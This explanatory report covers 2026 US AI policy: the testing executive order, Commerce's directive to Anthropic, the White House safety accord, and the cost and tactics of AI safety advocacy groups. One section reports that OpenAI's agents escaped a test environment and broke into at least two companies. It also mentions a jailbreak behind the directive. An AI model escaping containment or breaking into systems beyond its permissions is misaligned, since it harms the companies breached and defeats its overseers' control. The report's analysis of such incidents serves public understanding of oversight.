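The plan reported in May was to form a working group of officials and technology executives, which would consider options including formal government review of new models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, went further, suggesting that companies might release future models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that other officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block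 them.

The draft that reached Trump took the milder option, giving the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due to happen. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

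Twelve days later he signed a version with a 30-day window. Little else of substance had changed, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section covering these reviews authorises mandatory licensing.

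### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days later, in a move much closer to licensing, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to tell Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. A letter from five Democratic senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), describes the episode. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose, which accounts later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

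Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after talks with the administration.

The directive was consistent with the June order, because the order's ban on licensing covers only what the order itself authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Officials were alarmed but had no procedure ready, as the testing framework was still being written, so Commerce used a power that the senators call "infrequently used". This led to an abrupt worldwide shutdown over a problem that took 18 days to settle.

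### The OpenAI hack as a focusing event

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills affect policy. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition matters because officials who hear first can settle on a response, or play the problem down, before outsiders get involved.

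Mythos does not fit this definition well. Its announcement harmed nobody, and The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* reported that officials had known about the model since February. The episode was more like a private warning from a company, which officials then argued about for months.

The OpenAI hack can't explain why the administration changed direction. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Most of Washington probably found out when OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, seven weeks after Trump signed his order. Officials already had to finish the testing framework by 1 August.

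The behavior of OpenAI's agents may explain why the White House's focus changed between June and September. The June order treats frontier models as tools that criminals or foreign governments might misuse. It directs officials to measure models' hacking abilities and to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't address models that act against their developers' wishes. The September accord does address this risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that companies promised controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says these controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did.

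This is fairly strong evidence that the hack influenced the accord, since officials worried only about criminals using Mythos would have had little reason to write such a clause. But concern about control was not entirely new. On 5 June Trump had signed a memorandum saying that AI used by the security agencies should be "steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The accord extended that concern to the companies' own work.

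The public learned of both Mythos's abilities and the hack from the companies. Anthropic, which had long wanted more oversight of frontier models, chose to publicise what Mythos could do. If its announcement alarmed the White House, as most accounts say, the event was partly company advocacy, and we can't cleanly separate the event from the advocacy.

### Which explanations fit?

New capabilities best explain the timing of the May reports. According to The Verge, Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", and WIRED's sources also mention fears that criminals could use such models against critical infrastructure. A source for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that the White House cyber office had started on a testing framework before Anthropic released Mythos. But that framework was about AI used by federal, state and local governments,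 so Mythos could still be the reason officials thought of vetting models for general use. New capabilities can't explain why Trump rejected the order on 21 May and signed it on 2 June, since the models were no less dangerous on the earlier date.

Rivalry among officials helps explain the delay. Sacks left his post in March, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave too. TechCentral.ie describes a middle camp, led by the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wanted companies to show new models to the government voluntarily. Wiles and Bessent revived the order with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by mid-June Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

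Most of this comes from anonymous officials, who have reason to exaggerate their own side's part. WIRED's sources called the order a victory for Wiles. A source for Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks had won the shorter window, kept the scheme voluntary and pushed for the clause against licensing. Both accounts can be true, because Wiles got an order even though Sacks weakened it. But their rivalry doesn't explain why Wiles and Bessent wanted oversight. Bessent seems to have been worried about what Mythos could do to banks, which points back to capabilities as the explanation.

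Companies had the clearest influence on the order's text. Several warned that a 90-day window was too long, and the window became 30 days. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also sent edits to the draft testing framework in late July. WIRED reports that executives at several of the largest firms told officials that an order could not be put off forever, and that Trump approved it once he felt there was enough industry support for 30 days. Companies' requests therefore explain the order's form, and perhaps its survival.

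They do less to explain the 12 June directive, which Anthropic had good reason to oppose. Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models. That may have contributed to the directive, but Axios does not report that it did.

Public opinion probably mattered more in September than in May. Axios described Trump as caught between the AI companies and growing hostility to AI, including among Republicans, and Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that much of his movement favoured regulation. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, with the heads of famous companies at the White House and what CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) described as mounting calls for tighter guardrails. But voters were already uneasy when Trump cancelled the order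 in May, and a government trying to impress them would have had little reason to keep the contents of its testing framework secret. The December deadlines came after the election, when the prospect of a Democratic Congress writing a stricter law may have mattered more.

The most direct evidence of pressure from advocates is a remark by one of Axios's sources, who dismissed the cancelled order as "unnecessary" and "just something doomers wanted". This shows that opponents associated the order with AI safety groups, but not that those groups persuaded anyone to write it. The most detailed accounts of the negotiations, by WIRED and Axios, name officials, companies and executives but no advocacy group, though private advice might not appear in such accounts. Safety advocates had also made their case throughout Trump's first year back in office while his policy moved the other way. Their arguments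 only began to look useful to the White House after officials learned what the new models could do.

### Did advocates' earlier proposals shape the response?

Advocates may have had more influence through work they did before 2026. The idea of testing models before release already existed. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described the May plan as modelled on Britain's approach. A Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week said the British institute was the only government agency Anthropic had trusted with Mythos. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble tasks in the Biden order he had revoked.

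This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because officials in two countries had already tried the idea before the Trump administration suddenly needed it. The people who built the British institute deserve some of the credit, although American officials could also have copied CAISI's existing agreements with companies.

The accord's call for audits has more possible sources. The 2023 pause letter called for them, campaigns in California and New York tried and failed to get them into law, and Illinois required them in July 2026. In May, Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden, called in the New York Times for mandatory audits by expert bodies under government oversight. The accord's audits are voluntary and, so far as the published commitments show, not overseen by the government.

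Another possible model for the accord is company accounting rules. US law requires most listed companies to have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee on the board. The accord applies much the same structure to AI safety. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's AI task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those accounting rules. The accord may not have been based on them, but because it could have been, its similarity to what safety groups wanted is only weak evidence that they influenced it.

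### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for, and what it got

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by AI company employees, was published on 28 July, too late to influence the June order or the directive to Anthropic. It mentions "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases" and asks the government to build on it, so the testing framework can't count as a response, even though officials finished it a few days after the letter came out. The letter could have influenced the accord, but the two have little in common.

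| What the letter requested | Nearest action by the US government |
|---|---|
| An international effort | In June, WIRED reported that Bessent could start exploring talks with China about a similar framework |
| Technical and governance tools to pace development | Voluntary testing before release, and controls and audits inside each company |
| A focus on automated AI development | None in the June order or in the accord's published commitments |

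The accord's auditors could help with pacing if companies ever agreed on when to slow down. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on how developers could stop together, describes one scheme in which the same auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and no company has to pause after a bad result, even its own. The September letter on the New York State Assembly website called for something closer to the paper's scheme, a pacing agreement that companies would negotiate and outsiders could verify. The letter presented the agreement as an addition to government action, because events might move too fast for governments.

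White House officials had already heard OpenAI's Sam Altman argue for pacing. In September they chose measures that would make each company more careful without slowing any of them down.

### How critics and supporters judge the voluntary measures

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg, who had spoken to Trump before the president cancelled the May signing, called the accord "a start".

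The Congressional Research Service thought early access under the June order could help agencies find dangerous flaws sooner. It also said the voluntary scheme could fail if a major developer did not take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and changing the race between developers could reduce the risks. The five senators also want a statute, partly for the companies' benefit. They argue that sudden, secret restrictions make American models look unreliable and push customers towards Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University agreed that the administration's unpredictability was a problem, but thought customers chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt.

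Several of the companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, but the public evidence that they kept them was patchy, especially on protecting model weights. The Biden White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented those promises as a step towards an executive order and legislation, whereas Trump still opposed legislation when he signed the accord.

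The December deadlines make the accord easier to check. By 31 December, each of the six companies should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls should be in place, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for an external auditor just by signing a contract with one.

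## What do these activities cost, and do they help or hinder one another?

Groups that want to influence AI policy have limited money and staff, so doing more of one activity usually means doing less of another. Public records rarely give the cost of a single letter or bill, because they cover everything an organisation did in a year. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* and two Longterm Wiki database entries, *Center for AI Safety* (2026) and *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* (2026). It also includes a research institute's budget from Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) and figures from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by PauseAI's Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes.

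| Activity | Nearest figure | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | $46.2 million in 2025 | Everything the Future of Life Institute did, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities |
| Open letter | $7.2 million in 2024 | Everything the Center for AI Safety did |
| Briefing campaign | About $2 million a year (a guess) | ControlAI's staff in 2025, at an assumed $150,000 each |
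| Protests and local organising | Under $600,000 over three years | PauseAI, in more than 15 countries |
| Campaign on a bill | $772,000 in 2025 | One funder's grant to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047 |
| Fellowship programme | About $1.5 million a year (a guess) | Ten fellows, at an assumed $150,000 each |
| Think tank | $4.1 million in 2026 | Forethought, with about 13 staff |

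An open letter needs little more than a web page and many emails, but building an organisation whose emails famous scientists will answer is expensive. The Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5.0 million on payroll in 2025, though its accounts do not show how much of either went on that year's superintelligence statement.

The figure for a bill is a minimum. It leaves out other donors, the two other groups that sponsored SB 1047, and the senator's taxpayer-funded staff. It also comes from the year after the veto.

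The two guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two. ControlAI had fewer than 15 people in 2025. Forethought budgets about $320,000 per person, including overheads, and at that rate ControlAI would cost nearly $5 million a year. Even so, except for the whole budget of the largest institute, each of these activities costs less than the AI super PACs spent on one House primary in Manhattan.

### A formula for comparing them

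A simple way to compare efforts is to multiply three numbers:

expected value = change in the probability of a policy × worth of the policy × chance that it lasts

The first number is how much the campaign changes a bill's chance of passing. If the chance was 30% without the campaign and 32% with it, the number is two percentage points, whether or not the bill passes. The third number accounts for the possibility that a later government repeals the law or never enforces it.

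Suppose two policies are equally valuable and equally likely to last, but the campaign for one costs $2 million and the campaign for the other costs $20 million. If the cheaper campaign raises its policy's chances of adoption by one percentage point, the other has to raise its policy's chances by ten points to do as well per dollar.

In practice the answer depends on guesses. All the numbers in the next table are invented, and each policy is worth 100 units.

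| Campaign | Cost | Rise in probability | Chance it lasts | Value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2 million | 1 point | 50% | 0.25 |
| Large | $20 million | 8 points | 50% | 0.20 |
| Small, less optimistic | $2 million | 0.5 points | 50% | 0.13 |
| Large, more durable law | $20 million | 8 points | 80% | 0.32 |

The small campaign does better on the first pair of guesses. It does worse if it shifted the odds by half a percentage point instead of one, or if the large campaign's law is more likely to survive. Nobody can measure differences that small, because showing reliably that a type of campaign raises a bill's chances from 10% to 11% would require about 15,000 comparable bills with the campaign and another 15,000 without it.

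In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, ControlAI's staff estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a few years, and that $500 million a year would raise that to about 30%. If these guesses are right, the first $50 million a year buys more than four times as much probability per dollar as the next $450 million.

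The estimate makes the doubtful assumption that ControlAI faces little real opposition, because almost nobody wants to die. The donors to Leading the Future, the main industry network, are already fighting rules much milder than a ban, and they could oppose a ban simply because they think the danger is exaggerated. One reader told ControlAI that it was "enormously overestimating" its chances and asked for evidence that its forecasts had been right before.

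People also disagree about the value of a ban. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would fund ControlAI even at a 0.1% chance of success, while someone who expects it to cure most diseases would consider a successful campaign a disaster and give the ban a negative value in the formula.

### When one activity depends on another

The formula treats each effort as if it worked alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law has no chance without advocacy, a 2% chance with either a briefing campaign or a public movement, and a 10% chance with both. Removing either one would lower the chance by eight percentage points, so each group could truthfully tell donors that it added eight points, although together they added only ten.

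There is some evidence that AI advocates depend on one another in this way. ControlAI says the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement has "greatly helped" its briefings, but also that most of the lawmakers it met had never heard of the statement. So the statement gave the briefers something to show, and the briefers brought it to politicians it had not reached.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that briefings in turn need public support. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public backing. Following the activist Bill Moyer, Da Rui and Fournes see a need for four kinds of people: citizens who accept that the problem is real, organisers who turn their concern into pressure, reformers who work with officials, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. They count PauseAI among the organisers.

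This account of how movements work is reasonable, but Moyer's scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and da Rui and Fournes were raising money for the role they describe as missing. Politicians who ask for more public support may also be politely declining.

### Do radicals help moderates?

The best-studied interaction is the radical flank effect, in which a group with extreme demands or tactics changes support for moderate groups in the same cause. Radicals might increase that support by making moderates look reasonable by comparison, or reduce it by discrediting the whole cause.

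*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, the first about animal rights and the second about climate change. Participants read about an activist group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either within a year or over 15 years, and it either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

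| Average support for the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The two experiments used different scales, but each increase is small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical tactics also made people like the radical group much less, but had no detectable effect on support for the wider cause, such as climate policies.

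Radical demands did not reliably raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. This matters for AI because groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI combine a radical demand with conventional tactics. On this evidence, calling for a ban on superintelligence won't increase public support for a group that wants audits. It might still affect legislators, who negotiate bills and can treat a milder one as a compromise, but the experiments didn't test that.

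Simpson and colleagues note that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In politics, opponents also work hard to persuade people that moderates and radicals are the same.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect during a real protest. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The researchers surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards, according to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to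 become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

Nobody was randomly assigned to hear about the protests, which began the day after the United Nations climate summit opened. Following climate news that week might have led people both to learn more about Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit were the explanation, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with greater support for climate policies, but it did not. That is a fair point, but it also means that the protests apparently increased support for a moderate group without increasing support for its policies.

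Other studies are less encouraging. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably. In a separate survey of 250 people, 7% could say accurately what the group was demanding. Berglund and colleagues concluded that the group had been neither effective nor counterproductive in changing opinion on climate or oil and gas licences, although ministers used it to justify harsher laws against protest. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2022 study. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two more experiments.

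At best, then, a radical group might raise support for a moderate one by a few points. Damaging property for that gain would create serious legal and moral problems for AI activists. There is also a risk of violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat attributed to a member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

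### Too many researchers?

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws and was running out of money in 2025. That year he went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on US AI governance and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate.

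He thinks the ratio should be reversed. He argues that companies release dangerous models because it is profitable, and that a law could change that but more research will not. In his view, research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. He compares the field to a building site with one carpenter and five surveyors. He also complains that most of the research doesn't discuss any particular law.

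The count is rough. Green-Lowe sorted people mainly by job title and kept the list private. He left out his own ten staff, and counting them all as advocates would reduce the ratio to about 3.1. When he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy, the ratio fell to just under three.

Green-Lowe's reasoning is also open to question. He treats the value of the field's work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If quality rose in proportion to the number of researchers, and power in proportion to the number of advocates, moving people until the two groups were equal would raise that value by about 48%, but moving any more would lower it again. The formula therefore supports hiring many more advocates, but not making them the majority. In reality, neither quality nor power rises in proportion to staff numbers. Many lobbyists can use the same good draft, which favours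 his view, but a good researcher may make a poor lobbyist.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French non-profit CeSIA, reached a similar conclusion in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Segerie mainly argues that companies and governments are not applying the safety measures they already know about. Segerie also argues that officials need to hear a message several times from different people, so funders are wrong to consider a second group with the same message a waste. The paper cites Corporate Europe Observatory's count of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

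Segerie admits to having "skin in this game", and so did Green-Lowe, who was asking for donations. Their case is strongest against papers that no official has a use for, and weaker against work like the California report, which a governor requested and which shaped SB 53. Some research also helps advocates directly. In a 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, Social Change Lab tested which AI harms made people most willing to act. Environmental damage scored highest, at 100 on the trial's index, and human extinction lowest, at 14. A group that uses the same message for ministers and the public could learn from this result.

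### Should advocates be blunt about extinction?

ControlAI complains that other groups avoid talking about extinction from AI. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) accuses think tanks, testing organisations and government institutes of this, even when their staff privately fear extinction. He writes that experts warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction or superintelligence, and told it to stick to current issues. ControlAI ignored them, and more than 100 British politicians signed its statement.

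The signatures prove those experts wrong about whether politicians would listen. But one critic replied that few of those politicians have made the issue a priority, so the signatures don't show that bluntness changes more policy than quiet work on testing. Alfour answered that the argument was mainly about honesty. Alfour thinks someone who believes AI may kill everyone and works on AI policy has a duty to say so whatever the effect, a claim that evidence about tactics can't settle.

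Segerie gives an example of the caution that Alfour objects to. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials would dismiss the whole document if they did. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. Still, Segerie thinks it can be sensible to hold back in a first meeting, and suggests that cautious groups invite blunter speakers to their events.

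Nobody has measured how much access advocacy groups lose by being blunt. ControlAI has held over 300 meetings with lawmakers across several countries, so they clearly haven't shut it out. In Britain, however, it has met few ministers, and nobody can know whether a less blunt group of the same size would have met more.

### Can public pressure backfire?

One risk of campaigning is that AI safety becomes one party's cause and the other party rejects it. Some advocates think this began to happen under President Biden, but they blame an executive order that advisers and officials worked out with his administration, not a mass campaign. Private work can therefore polarise an issue too. To prevent this, Green-Lowe proposes endorsing only bills that have sponsors from both parties. The damage was also less lasting than it looked in early 2025, since Republican governors and senators helped defeat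 the moratorium on state laws that summer, and Trump signed his own order on testing models a year later.

Warnings about AI may also frighten governments into racing to build powerful AI instead of stopping it. A reader of ControlAI's plan argued that such warnings had already led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learn AI could be a superweapon will want one. ControlAI replied that the founders were an entrepreneur and an AI researcher doing what such people normally do, and that decisions in a democracy involve many more people, which favours caution. This is only partly reassuring, because democracies have built nuclear weapons. Briefers therefore have reason to explain that nobody may be able to control a superintelligence, as well as that it would be powerful.

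### What can one person do?

Someone with a few hours would probably achieve the most by contacting a legislator who represents them and has a vote coming up. The field experiments on constituent contact found effects in state legislatures, on small bills, when several people wrote or called. Sending a standard email to a national politician is likely to do less, because ControlAI's supporters and others have already sent more than 160,000 messages through its tools. Da Rui and Fournes say that politicians care more about the number of messages than about how well they are written. They may be right, but a tactic becomes less effective as it becomes common, and a short meeting between a legislator and three neighbours is still unusual. Signing an open letter takes a minute and achieves little unless the signatory works for one of the AI companies.

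A specialist can offer expertise, which is scarcer. Green-Lowe estimated that a congressional aide has about one hour a year for any given policy proposal. A lawyer who finds the flaw in a clause, or a security engineer who can explain an incident in two pages, saves the aide most of that hour. LawAI's analysis of the moratorium deal had an effect within a day because it addressed the exact text one senator was deciding on. People who want to do this full time can apply for a fellowship. GovAI, a British research centre, reports that people from its training programmes have gone on to work in the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. A good researcher could help without becoming a lobbyist by choosing questions that an official has to answer this year.

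A donor should ask what a group would do with the next $1,000 or $1 million. One donor supplied 99% of the Future of Life Institute's income in 2025, so a small gift there would change very little. PauseAI said in 2026 that its money would run out in October. A donor should still look at a group's record over several years, including the campaigns it lost, because a group can be both short of money and ineffective. Americans should also check the group's legal form, which affects whether the gift is tax-deductible. A larger donor could pay for a randomised test of ControlAI's briefings, on condition that the results are published even if the briefings don't work.
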